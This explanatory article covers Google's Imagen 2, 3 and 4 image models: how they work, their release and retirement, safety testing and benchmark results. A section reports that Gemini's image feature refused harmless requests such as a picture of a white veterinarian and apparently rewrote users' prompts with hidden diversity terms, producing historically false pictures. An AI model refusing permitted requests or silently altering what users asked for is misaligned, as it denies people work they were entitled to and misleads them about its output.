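# Imagen 2, 3 and 4: Google's text-to-image models and their SynthID watermark

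## From a withheld research model to a released product, 2022 to 2026

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the text-to-image models Imagen 2, 3 and 4, which produced pictures from written descriptions called prompts. Google released Imagen 2 in December 2023, Imagen 3 in 2024 and Imagen 4 in 2025. Businesses and developers paid to use them through Google's cloud, while the public used them in Google's chatbot and on an experimental website. Google has since retired all three. It set 17 August 2026 as the shutdown date for the last of them and now directs users to its Gemini image models, which it markets as Nano Banana. Google's researchers had described the first Imagen in May 2022 but declined to release it.

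### How a prompt becomes a picture

The Imagen models are diffusion models, which means that they learn to remove noise from images. In training, software takes a captioned image and mixes random noise into it. The model then estimates the clean image from the noisy one and the caption. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the paper on the first Imagen, write the noisy image as

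z = αx + σε

where x is the clean image, ε is the noise, and α and σ set how much of each goes into the mix. Training adjusts the model to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and x, averaged over many images, captions and noise levels.

To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise. The model estimates a clean image that would fit both the noise and the prompt, and the software uses that estimate to compute a slightly less noisy version. This process repeats until no noise remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

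A separate language model converts the words of a prompt into lists of numbers, which the image model takes as input. The first Imagen used T5-XXL, a 4.6-billion-parameter language model that Google had trained on text alone. Saharia and colleagues left it unchanged, and their main finding was that enlarging the language model improved the pictures more than enlarging the image model did.

They also needed a way to make the picture follow the prompt closely. In a tenth of the training examples they blanked out the caption, so that the same model learned to remove noise with and without a description. At each step of generation the model makes both estimates of the noise, and the software combines them:

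combined estimate = w × (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) × (estimate without prompt)

At w = 1 the second term vanishes. Above 1, the formula exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, so the picture matches the prompt better. But a high w also pushed pixel values outside the range of real images and produced garish, unnatural colours. To correct this, the researchers rescaled the extreme values at every step.

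The first Imagen worked directly on pixels, using a chain of three diffusion models. The first, with 2 billion parameters, made a 64 × 64 pixel image. The second enlarged it to 256 × 256 and the third to 1024 × 1024, and both also used the prompt as they added detail. The composition was therefore settled while the image was small and needed little computation, since the finished image has 256 times as many pixels as the first.

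Latent diffusion saves computation in another way. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains for Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, one network compresses each training image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent representation. The diffusion model works only on these grids, and a decoder turns each denoised grid into pixels. *Imagen 3* (Imagen 3 Team, Google, 2024) describes Google's model as a latent diffusion model that produces images of 1024 × 1024 pixels by default. Users could then have an image enlarged two, four or eight times, but the model no longer needed to build every picture up from a thumbnail.

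### Why Google withheld the first Imagen

Google withheld the first Imagen for reasons other than image quality. Human raters preferred its pictures to those of competitors, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but Saharia and colleagues published neither the code nor a public demonstration.

One reason for withholding the model was that people could use it for harassment or to spread misinformation. The paper weighs this risk against the value of letting outsiders audit the system, and leaves the question of how to balance the two to future work on what it calls "responsible externalization".

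Google's researchers were more concerned about the training data. They had trained Imagen on about 460 million image-text pairs from Google's internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION-400M, a public web dataset. They had filtered part of the data for pornography and toxic language, but an outside audit of LAION-400M had found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The paper cites that finding in judging Imagen unsuitable for public use. It also raises concerns about consent, because people often don't know that their pictures are in such datasets.

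In small internal tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It also drew people less convincingly than other subjects. When raters compared an Imagen picture with a real photograph, they picked Imagen's as the more realistic about 39% of the time, and about 44% of the time when the researchers excluded prompts that mentioned people.

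Google dealt with misuse of its later releases mainly by controlling access. It never published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Imagen 2, 3 or 4, so every request ran on Google's own computers, where it could screen prompts, block images, add a watermark and cut off customers. This is a workable answer to the misuse problem described in the 2022 paper, although its strength depends on how well the filters work. Bias proved harder to address, and Google's attempt to correct it failed publicly in February 2024, when the company paused its chatbot's generation of images of people.

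Google disclosed less about its training data as its models became more widely available. The 2022 paper named LAION-400M and gave approximate sizes for its sources, so readers could connect the model to the audit. *Imagen 3* describes the data as a large dataset of images, text and annotations and explains how Google filtered out unsafe, low-quality and AI-generated images, but it names no source and gives no size. The filtering may well have removed much of what the audit had found in LAION-400M, but outsiders cannot check this, and filtering does not address consent.

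### Who got access, and when

The public first got to use Imagen through a limited trial in AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out experimental models. Google announced the trial in late 2022, and it let users make little more than imaginary cities and cartoon monsters.

In May 2023 Google announced Imagen for Vertex AI, the platform through which companies and developers use its models. According to Google Cloud, image generation and editing became "generally available" as restricted features on 17 July. This meant they were ready for regular commercial use, but customers still needed approval through a Google Cloud sales representative. The same release allowed approved customers to generate human faces, except those of children and celebrities, only fourteen months after the researchers had named people as a weak point.

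Google released Imagen 2 on the same terms on 13 December 2023. AI News (2023) reported that it became the default image model on Vertex AI, but only for customers on Google's allowlist. PetaPixel's *Google's Latest AI Image Generator Does Text and Logos Too* (2023) put the word "launched" in quotation marks for that reason. New features included logo design and legible text in several languages.

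Google released Imagen 2 to the general public in February 2024 by adding it to Bard, the chatbot it renamed Gemini that month, and to ImageFX, an experimental website for generating images. This was the main change from 2022, because ordinary users in the countries where Google offered these products could now generate images for free. Until then, a Google employee had approved each customer for image generation.

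Google changed the order of release with Imagen 3, which reached consumers before most businesses. It announced the model in May 2024, tested it with selected creators and opened it to ImageFX users in the United States that August. Google Cloud opened image generation with Imagen 3 to all its customers in December, but limited the editing and customisation features to those on an allowlist. On 6 February 2025 Google added the model to the Gemini API, a simpler route for developers who did not want a full cloud contract.

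Imagen 4 reached customers much faster. Google announced it on 20 May 2025 and immediately offered a preview on Vertex AI. On 24 June it added previews of the standard model and the more expensive Ultra version to the Gemini API. On 14 August it declared both generally available there, along with a cheaper version called Fast. Twelve days later Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana model, to which it would later direct Imagen's users.

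### Terms, indemnity and prices

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars users from making material such as sexual content, harassment and deceptive misinformation. The 2022 paper had named the last two as kinds of misuse. Under its terms for the Gemini API, Google does not claim to own the content that users generate.

In October 2023 Google Cloud began to offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to take on certain legal claims against them. It covers claims that Google infringed copyright by training on someone's work, and claims about the output as long as the customer was not deliberately trying to infringe. The video software company invideo says the indemnity extends to Vertex AI's image services but advises customers to check whether Imagen 4 is on Google's current list. People who used Bard or ImageFX for free had no such protection. The indemnity determined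 who would pay if photographers or artists sued over the use of their work and won, but it did not address their objections to that use.

Google charged 3 US cents an image for Imagen 3 when it arrived on the Gemini API. For the Imagen 4 preview, Geekflare's *Imagen 4 Is Now in Gemini API* lists prices of 4 cents for the standard model and 6 cents for Ultra, with limited free use in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. In July 2026, Rapidevelopers, a third-party guide, listed the same two prices and 2 cents for Fast.

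### The retirement

Google discontinued the Imagen line in stages, and the timetable was not the same everywhere. The dates below come from Google's release notes for the Gemini API and from Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI*.

| Service | Models | Date | What Google announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Imagen 3 | 10 November 2025 | Shut down |
| Gemini API | Imagen 4 and Imagen 4 Ultra, preview versions | 17 February 2026 | Shut down |
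| Vertex AI | Imagen 4 previews and an Imagen 2 editing preview | 19 March 2026 | Customers should move before this date |
| Vertex AI | Released versions of Imagen 2, 3 and 4, including editing | 30 June 2026 | Customers should move before this date |
| Gemini API | Imagen 4, Imagen 4 Ultra and Imagen 4 Fast | 17 August 2026 | Shutdown planned |

Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, also published differing shutdown dates. An early version of its guide *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gave 24 June 2026 for every Imagen model on both services. A Japanese version gave 30 June as the earliest date, and Firebase later changed the English guide to "as early as August 17, 2026". These dates are best read as postponements of one shutdown, because each version applies its date to all of Google and the later versions no longer include the June dates.

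Some evidence suggests that Google did not switch Imagen off for everyone at the end of June. In *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that an Imagen 4 request worked in an existing Vertex AI project on 27 July. The same request failed in a newly created project and was still failing on 3 August. Google may have closed Imagen to new projects first, though one user's account is not enough to establish that.

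17 August is the date to use for the final shutdown on both services, although neither service's release notes confirm that the last models were shut down that day. The Gemini API notes were checked up to 13 October, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (Vertex AI's notes under the name it took in April 2026) up to 27 August. When Firebase revised a Chinese version of its guide in or after October, it kept the date but removed the words "as early as".

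Google's recommended replacement for Imagen also changed. In March Google Cloud told customers to move from all the released Imagen versions to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. But it had also listed that model for retirement on 2 October 2026, so a customer who switched at the end of June could expect to have to move again about three months later. Firebase later recommended Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) in place of Imagen 4 and Imagen 4 Fast, and Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) in place of Imagen 4 Ultra. On 6 October Google released Nano Banana 2.1 and marked Nano Banana 2 as deprecated, without a shutdown date.

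The new Gemini models can return text along with a picture and let users edit an image by conversation, but they lack some of Imagen's controls. According to Firebase, an Imagen user could request several images at once, choose the file format, set whether pictures could include people, and turn off the watermark. The Gemini models return one PNG file per request, always with a watermark, and allow people by default. Most developers can still get several images by sending the request several times.

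Mask-based editing was harder to replace. A mask is a second image that marks exactly which pixels the model may change, so a retailer can replace the background of a photograph without altering the product. Google released a version of Imagen 3 for this, but never one of Imagen 4. In *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30* (2026), another thread on Google's forum, a developer whose app relied on masks wrote that the recommended Gemini model did not appear to accept them. Someone else in the thread planned to switch to FLUX Fill, a competing tool, because describing the area in words was less accurate.

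Some customers had a legal or contractual problem instead. *Imagen 4.0 deprecation and Canada-hosted alternatives* describes a company whose clients required their models to run in Canada, where Imagen 4 appeared to be the only image generator Google offered. Unless Google offered a replacement there, the company expected to remove image generation from those clients' service.

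## Gemini's pictures of people and the safety controls around Imagen

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, on 1 February 2024 and stopped it from generating pictures of people three weeks later. By then users had shown that it drew Nazi-era soldiers as people of colour and refused many requests for pictures of white people. The public evidence suggests that these errors came more from how Google had adapted Imagen 2 for the chatbot than from the image model itself. Google allowed pictures of people again with Imagen 3 and published results from its safety tests of that model, but few of those results concern the kind of error users had found.

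### Launch, complaints and pause

In *Bard's latest updates*, which announced the English-language feature, Google promised that guardrails and safer training data would limit violent, offensive and sexually explicit images, and that filters would prevent pictures of named people. The announcement did not mention any adjustment to the range of people the chatbot drew.

Complaints spread on the social network X on 20 and 21 February. Users posted Gemini's pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and Vikings of various races. One wrote that asking for more historically accurate pictures had made the results less accurate. A former Google engineer said it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

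On 21 February Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, admitted the historical errors. He said images for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, would continue to reflect Google's users worldwide, but Google would adjust the system for historical requests. The next morning Google paused all pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation on 23 February. On 27 February the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's text and image responses had "shown bias" and promised better launch procedures and testing.

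### The two faults Google described

Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. The tuning did not account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

One of the prompts that caused the outcry asked for an illustration of a German soldier in 1943. Like "someone walking a dog", it doesn't specify race or sex. Anyone might walk a dog, so it makes sense to vary the person across pictures. The date and the army largely determine the soldier's race and sex, but Gemini varied them anyway. The Verge described one set of results as showing what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

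The second fault was that Gemini wrongly classed some prompts as sensitive and refused to produce a picture. It affected prompts like "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples of a request that Gemini should follow. The user has stated the race in this prompt, so the diversity tuning has nothing to fill in. Raghavan did not say what triggered the refusals, although users' reports suggest that asking for a white person was sometimes enough. He wrote that the caution had grown "over time", but did not say whether this happened before or after the launch, so it is unclear whether earlier testing could have caught it.

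The same request could produce different results. On a desktop computer, The Verge's reporter could not get Gemini to draw a 1943 soldier, but a colleague received the set of three images.

### Did Gemini rewrite the prompts?

Raghavan wrote of "tuning" but did not say what Google had tuned. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into prompts before passing them to the image model. OpenAI had introduced a similar technique for DALL-E 2 in July 2022. The other evidence was a user's claim to have made Gemini describe the system, but this is weak evidence because chatbots can invent descriptions of how they work. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* stated as fact that Gemini rewrote prompts.

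The most detailed account comes from anonymous employees and appeared in Pirate Wires, an outlet fiercely critical of Google's diversity policies. According to Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, Gemini sent each image request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained this model on examples written by another language model, which worked from several pages of instructions on diversity. A request for a car mechanic might come back as several prompts, each giving the mechanic a different ethnicity and adding details such as clothing or a tool. The system then checked the new prompts against safety rules, generated the images and checked those too.

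Raghavan mentions none of this in his post. Google Cloud documents a prompt rewriter for Imagen on Vertex AI, which uses a language model and is offered as a way to get better pictures. Google has therefore put a language model between the user and Imagen in at least one product, but this does not establish what the chatbot did in February 2024.

Prompt rewriting would explain the errors well. If a request for a German soldier in 1943 was rewritten to specify an Asian woman, the image model followed its prompt when it drew one. Rewriting would also explain why adding "historically accurate" did not help, since the inserted terms would still have been in the prompt.

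### Bias, a careless remedy or a rushed launch

Many conservatives saw the episode as proof of bias against white people. Elon Musk called Gemini "racist", and Reason reported that Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, had asked Google's parent company for its internal documents on the system, including any about promoting diversity. The refusals are the best evidence for this view. Solana's sources also said that colleagues had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. The Free Press interviewed former employees who described pressure to favour minority candidates, but their accounts concern hiring and do little to explain why the image tool failed.

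It is well established that Gemini treated requests for pictures of white people worse, and Pichai himself used the word "bias". Raghavan denied that this was intentional, and Albergotti (2024) concluded in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* that nobody at Google had set out to produce such pictures. According to The Decoder, Meta's image generator also drew people of colour as Founding Fathers and popes when the news site Axios tested it. This suggests that the companies shared a technique, and weakens explanations based only on Google's internal culture.

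A second interpretation is that the failure was a careless remedy for a real problem. Brookings cites a Bloomberg analysis of Stable Diffusion, which found that its pictures rarely showed women as doctors, lawyers or judges. The first Imagen had shown similar tendencies in Google's own tests. Platformer adds that a chatbot usually has no information about who is asking or whom they expect to see, so a mixed set of pictures is more likely to include a suitable one. Mobile World Live reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the feature "well-intended" but said that Google had applied it "too bluntly". Besides being inaccurate, some of the pictures effectively erased the racial and sexual discrimination of the periods they showed.

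Others blamed haste. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*). Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to solve it in time. But if colleagues did warn the team, as Solana's sources said, Google already knew of the problem, and more testing would have helped only if someone had been willing to delay the launch.

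The second and third readings are compatible and fit the public evidence best. Google tried to correct stereotyping without making an adequate exception for historical prompts, and released the correction before fixing that. But Gemini still treated users unequally when it refused prompts because of the race specified, regardless of what Google intended.

### People return under Imagen 3

On 26 February 2024 Hassabis said that Google planned to restore the feature within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Six months later, in late August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers and business customers writing in English. Google still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and excessively gory,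 violent or sexual scenes. It credited technical improvements, better test sets and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It did not explain how its handling of prompts had changed.

Free users could make other kinds of pictures with Imagen 3 before they could make pictures of people. Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, found that some free accounts could generate people in early 2025, about a year after the pause.

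### The controls, from training data to customer settings

Google's first safeguard applies to the training data. For Imagen 3, the company removed unsafe and violent images, along with captions that were unsafe or contained personal information. It also reviewed how the data represented different groups of people. A model trained on few violent pictures should be worse at making them, but filtering does less to prevent misuse that combines ordinary subjects, such as a politician and a prison cell.

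The next controls act on the prompt. A filter can reject a request that names a real person or asks for something Google prohibits. If the product also rewrites prompts, a filter that runs before the rewriting doesn't check the final prompt sent to the image model. In Solana's account of Gemini, the safety check came after the rewriting.

Production filters check prompts and finished images at the time of use and can block either. *Imagen 3* lists them as a way to protect privacy, limit misinformation and reduce harmful output, alongside the SynthID watermark, which marks a picture without blocking it. The report doesn't explain how the filters work or how often they are wrong. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) is even vaguer, stating only that the safeguards "may include" production filtering.

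Companies that used Imagen through Vertex AI had some control beyond the setting for whether pictures could include people. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes built-in safety filters that help customers block output that would be harmful in their use. It warns that Imagen could still produce images that were offensive, insensitive or wrong for their context, and tells customers to do their own testing. Companies that built products with Imagen were therefore partly responsible for what those products showed.

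Stricter filters are not always better. The Imagen 3 paper points out that a model that refused every request would break no safety policy but would be useless. Filters can also only withhold a historically false picture, not correct it, so the first of the two faults Raghavan described needed a different fix.

### What the fairness and safety tests found

Google compared Imagen 2 and Imagen 3 in two fairness tests. In the first, the development team used generic prompts that call for a person, and software classified the people in the images by perceived gender, age and skin tone. In the second, which used the same three characteristics, a separate team generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. Skin tone was measured on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

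| Test | Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompts | Prompts whose images all showed one perceived gender | 50.00% | 15.48% |
| Generic prompts | Prompts whose images all fell in one skin-tone group | 25.89% | 19.66% |
| Generic prompts | Prompts whose images all fell in one age group | 36.16% | 25.94% |
| 140 professions | Skin tones 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| 140 professions | Skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
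| 140 professions | Skin tones 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 140 professions | Perceived women, where gender was clear | 30% | 36% |
| 140 professions | Perceived women who looked under 35 | 94% | 86% |
| 140 professions | Perceived men who looked under 35 | 64% | 60% |

The first three rows measure variety within each prompt's images, which can't be seen in an average across prompts. If a model draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman, half the people in an equal mix of the two will be women, even though each prompt produced only one gender. Imagen 3 improved greatly on this measure.

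The professions test shows a smaller change. Imagen 3 still drew nearly two men for every woman, and the women looked young much more often than the men did. The darkest skin tones made up 0.3% of the results, or roughly 40 of 14,000 images. Google says it wants pictures to reflect that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse, but it sets no target proportions. The figures therefore show the direction of change but not how much change Google intended.

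Neither set of figures would have exposed the February failure. A chatbot that varied the people in every picture would score very well on the first three rows, even if it also varied them in pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Google's testers did check for this problem by looking for pictures that did not match the group a prompt named outright or implied through history or culture. They found that the model behaved as users would expect. The report gives no number of prompts or error rate for this check, although it is the one most directly relevant to the failure.

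The content-safety results are also reported mostly in words rather than numbers. In the development tests, with the recommended filters on, Imagen 3 broke Google's policies about as often as Imagen 2 or less often. These tests used an automated classifier that judged the prompt and picture together, because a harmless caption such as "image of a pig" becomes abusive beside a picture of someone from a marginalised group. In the separate team's tests, total violations fell and no policy area became measurably worse. That team also tried to make fake login pages, false credentials and malicious QR codes, and found no evidence that Imagen 3 offered fraudsters more than they could already get from open-source generators or an image search.

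Google's results show that Imagen 3 produced fewer rule violations than its predecessor, but Google did not report how often the model wrongly refused requests. The results therefore don't show whether it refused fewer legitimate requests, although over-caution was one of the two faults Raghavan had identified.

### Why tests of the model can miss a fault in the product

Testing Imagen alone can miss failures that occur in a chatbot, where other software may change the prompt before Imagen receives it and filter the picture afterwards. For example, Imagen might pass a test by producing a plausible picture of a German soldier in 1943. If the chatbot then adds "Asian woman" to the same request, Imagen receives a prompt that the tester never tried. Making Imagen follow prompts more closely could even make this kind of failure more consistent.

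Filters raise the same difficulty. The image model might be able to draw a white veterinarian, but the chatbot might never pass it the request. Only a test of the complete product can detect such a refusal.

Google's paper *Imagen 3* warns that products built on the model may perform differently from the version Google tested, and says that each application undergoes further safety reviews. The paper gives no results from those reviews.

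### The review before release

*Imagen 3* describes four kinds of testing. The developers tested the model while they were building it and used the results to improve it. A group outside the development team ran separate "assurance" tests to inform the release decision, using data it kept out of training so that the model could not learn the answers. Red teamers, both specialists and recruited participants, tried to provoke violations, and Google lists historical inaccuracies among the things they looked for.

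The fourth kind of testing came from outside Google. Academic, civil-society and commercial groups tested Imagen 3 in their areas of expertise, which ranged from social harms to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google paid them, but they chose their own methods and wrote their reports independently. The published account omits the groups' names and findings. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, then reviewed the evidence and decided on release.

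Google described a similar process for Imagen 4 in much less detail. The May 2025 model card covers development tests, assurance tests, red teaming and the Council, but doesn't mention outside testers. Google may still have used them, but the shorter format can't explain the omission, because the equally brief Imagen 3 model card mentions them.

The Imagen 4 card charts the model's picture quality against that of its rivals but contains no safety or fairness figures. It states that Imagen 4 performed as well as Imagen 3 or better in the development safety tests. It lists the subjects of the assurance tests, including child safety and the representation of people, but gives no results. The card therefore does not show whether the gaps in skin tone, gender and age that remained in Imagen 3 narrowed.

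## How much better Imagen 3 and 4 became

In Google's tests, human raters preferred Imagen 3 to Imagen 2 about 70% of the time. Independent votes later supported Google's claim that the December 2024 version of Imagen 3 beat its main rivals. Imagen 4 became much better at putting legible text in pictures, but in one large public vote its standard version did no better than a late version of Imagen 3.

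### What Google disclosed about training

Google trained Imagen 3 on images with original captions, which came from web pages or were written by people, and captions written by Gemini models. A web caption for a photograph of a kitchen might just read "our new home", which teaches a model nothing about the copper kettle on the stove. A caption that mentions the kettle, its colour and its position teaches the model the kind of detail that people ask for in long prompts. Google used several Gemini models and varied their instructions so that the captions would not all be worded alike.

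Filtering out AI-generated images kept the model from learning their flaws. Google also removed duplicates and gave similar images less weight in training. Without this step, a model may memorise a picture it trains on too often and produce near-copies for loosely related prompts.

These steps should all help, but Google published no experiment measuring the effect of leaving any one out. The 2022 paper on the first Imagen had measured the effect of the language model's size. For Imagen 3, Google did not disclose the number of parameters, the language model that processed the prompt or the amount of computation. The Imagen 4 model card lists almost the same training steps in almost the same words, so it doesn't explain why the newer model was better.

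### How Google tested Imagen 3

Google compared six models: Imagen 2, Imagen 3, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. Raters saw two images side by side, in shuffled positions, without knowing which models had made them. They chose the image they would rather have received for the prompt, or said they were indifferent. Google collected 2,500 ratings for each pair of models on each question and set of prompts, and 366,569 ratings overall, from 3,225 people recruited by an outside platform.

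Raters also judged narrower qualities in separate studies. They had to ignore flaws and style when judging prompt–image alignment, which is how fully a picture shows what the prompt describes. They judged visual appeal without seeing the prompt.

Google turned the choices into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often raters will prefer the higher-scoring one. The standard formula is

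predicted share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

On GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts from professional designers, Imagen 3 scored 1,098 and Imagen 2 scored 941. With a gap of 157 points, Imagen 3 would be expected to win about 71% of comparisons, and raters preferred it in 69.9%. The two percentages differ slightly because each model's single score is fitted to its results against all five other models.

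### Where Imagen 3 was strong and weak

The table shows the main results from the paper *Imagen 3*. The first four rows are Elo scores and the last is the share of pictures with the right number of objects.

| Test | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, GenAI-Bench | 941 | 1,098 | Stable Diffusion 3: 1,047 |
| Prompt–image alignment, GenAI-Bench | 950 | 1,083 | Stable Diffusion 3: 1,047 |
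| Visual appeal, GenAI-Bench | 943 | 1,095 | Midjourney v6: 1,101 |
| Long descriptions | 971 | 1,193 | Midjourney v6: 1,079 |
| Exact counting | 38.3% | 58.6% | DALL-E 3: 46.0% |

Imagen 3's biggest lead was on long descriptions, where it scored 114 points more than Midjourney v6 and won 63% of their direct comparisons. The prompts averaged 136 words, and raters in a pilot study struggled to check a picture against that much text. So Google used detailed captions of real photographs as prompts, and asked raters which generated picture better matched the original photograph. The result is consistent with the theory that detailed captions help, but doesn't prove it.

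Midjourney v6 led on visual appeal, by only 6 points on GenAI-Bench but by 48 on DALL-E 3 Eval, a set of 170 prompts from OpenAI.

Counting improved by about 20 percentage points but remained unreliable. Imagen 3 did well when a prompt asked for one object, but its accuracy was 51.6 points lower when the prompt asked for five. Google said the hardest requests for every model it tested also included relative size, actions and phrases that combine several objects, such as "one red hat and a black glass book".

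Automated measures of image quality did not match human raters' preferences. One common measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. Stable Diffusion XL scored 13.2 and Imagen 3 scored 17.2, yet raters on GenAI-Bench preferred Imagen 3 to Stable Diffusion XL 77.7% of the time. Google attributed Imagen 3's weaker FID to a deliberate choice of more vivid colours. Because people use Imagen to make pictures they like, the raters' choices are the better evidence.

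### How far to trust Google's numbers

To reduce bias, Google hid from raters which model was its own and let no one take part in more than a tenth of the studies. But Google also chose the rivals and the prompts, and Imagen 3's lead depended heavily on the prompts. In overall preference, Imagen 3 led the next model by 51 points on GenAI-Bench, 15 on DrawBench (the 200 prompts from the first Imagen paper) and 11 on DALL-E 3 Eval. On DrawBench, raters preferred it to Stable Diffusion 3 in 50.9% of comparisons. With 2,500 ratings, chance could easily produce that result between two equally good models.

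In December 2024 Google released an improved Imagen 3 and repeated the study with five newer rivals, this time only on GenAI-Bench, where the original Imagen 3's lead had been largest. The new version scored 1,115 for overall preference. The original scored 1,053, behind two of the newer rivals, Recraft V3 (1,078) and Ideogram v2 (1,059). Raters preferred the new version to the original in 58.8% of comparisons, the same share that the 62-point gap predicts.

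The original Imagen 3 was no worse in December, when it scored 1,053, than in August, when it scored 1,098. An Elo score depends on which other models are in the comparison, so the two scores are on different scales. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* reports a later test in which the first Nano Banana model scored 942 for overall preference on GenAI-Bench, almost the same as Imagen 2's 941 in 2024. Nano Banana was competing against much stronger models, so these scores don't show whether the two are equally good.

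Even within one study, a model can score higher than another without beating it in a direct comparison. In the December results for visual quality, the original Imagen 3 scored 38 points higher than Midjourney v6 because it did better against the other models. When raters compared the two directly, they chose Midjourney's picture 51.3% of the time, which is close to a tie.

### What Google claimed for Imagen 4

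Google claimed less for Imagen 4 than it had for Imagen 3. The 2025 model card describes the model's score for overall preference on GenAI-Bench only as "one of the highest". The card charts Elo scores and win rates for overall preference but gives no results for alignment or visual appeal, which Google also had raters judge. The human evaluation no longer included the long-description and counting tests, in which Imagen 3 had beaten its rivals most clearly.

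The card also plots each model's score against its speed, but Google got the speeds in three ways. For models that software can call directly through an API, it took the median time over all 1,600 prompts. For models available only through a website or app, it timed ten images, and for the rest it used published estimates. The speed comparison is therefore rough, and Google warns that times vary with load and location.

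*Imagen 4 is faster, but GPT is still the GOAT*, a small outside test published on a developer's blog, Notes by Lex, estimated that Imagen 4 was five to ten times as fast as OpenAI's first GPT image model. On one prompt, Imagen 4 took 8.0 seconds and OpenAI's model took 58.7. The developer still preferred OpenAI's model for quality and for following the prompt.

Google's list of Imagen 4's weaknesses repeats the Imagen 3 list almost word for word, including the red hat and glass book examples. The list still includes counting, but the card gives no new counting score, so it doesn't show whether Imagen 4 improved on Imagen 3's 58.6%. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index still dated the card 20 May 2025 more than a year later. Google had released Imagen 4 Fast in the meantime without adding results for it.

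### The gain in text rendering

*Imagen 4 is now available in the Gemini API and Google AI* (Fortin, Vernade and Odoom, 2025) introduced the model to developers and promised "significantly improved text rendering" over Google's earlier image models. This was Google's most specific claim about Imagen 4.

An outside test, *OneIG-Bench* (2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the AI company StepFun, supports them. It gives Imagen 3 a text score of 0.343 and Imagen 4 a score of 0.805, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.857 and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 scored 0.865. Imagen 4's other gains over Imagen 3 were small. For example, its alignment score rose from 0.843 to 0.857, the highest in the test.

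A score of 0.805 does not mean that 80% of the pictures had correct text. The researchers used software to read the text in each picture and counted the edits, such as changed or missing letters, needed to correct it. They then combined three measures:

text score = 1 − (edits/100) × (1 − share of pictures fully correct) × (1 − share of words correct)

where edits is the average per picture, capped at 100. On short prompts Imagen 4 needed about 18 edits per picture, got 36% of the words right and produced fully correct text in 18% of pictures. These figures give a score of about 0.90, because the formula multiplies three numbers below 1 and the product is small.

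The share of fully correct pictures is more useful to someone who needs a finished poster. For Imagen 3, it was about 7% on short and medium prompts and zero on long ones. Imagen 4 raised it to about 18% on short and medium prompts and 6% on long ones. The test was strict, counting even a misplaced capital letter as an error. GPT-4o did no better on short prompts. Imagen 4 improved most on long prompts, where the share of correct words rose from 37% to 75%. Even so, a business would have had to check every picture and discard many.

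### What independent rankings found

The best independent check on Google's December 2024 study is Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by blind votes between pairs of pictures. In a version from autumn 2026, the improved Imagen 3 scored 915. Every rival from Google's study scored lower except Amazon's Nova Canvas, which is not listed. Imagen 3's 47-point lead over Recraft V3 corresponds to an expected win rate of about 57%, close to the 55.2% from Google's raters. The rivals are in a different order than in Google's study, with Recraft V3 behind FLUX1.1 [pro], Ideogram v2 and Midjourney v6.

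On the same board, the standard version of Imagen 4 scored only 910, 5 points below the improved Imagen 3. That gap is well within the margin of error of about 10 points on each score. Imagen 4 Fast scored 883. Only Imagen 4 Ultra, at 997, was clearly better than Imagen 3, and its lead implies that it would win about 62% of comparisons between the two. The standard model's progress on text evidently did not make voters prefer its pictures overall, perhaps because most prompts did not ask for much text.

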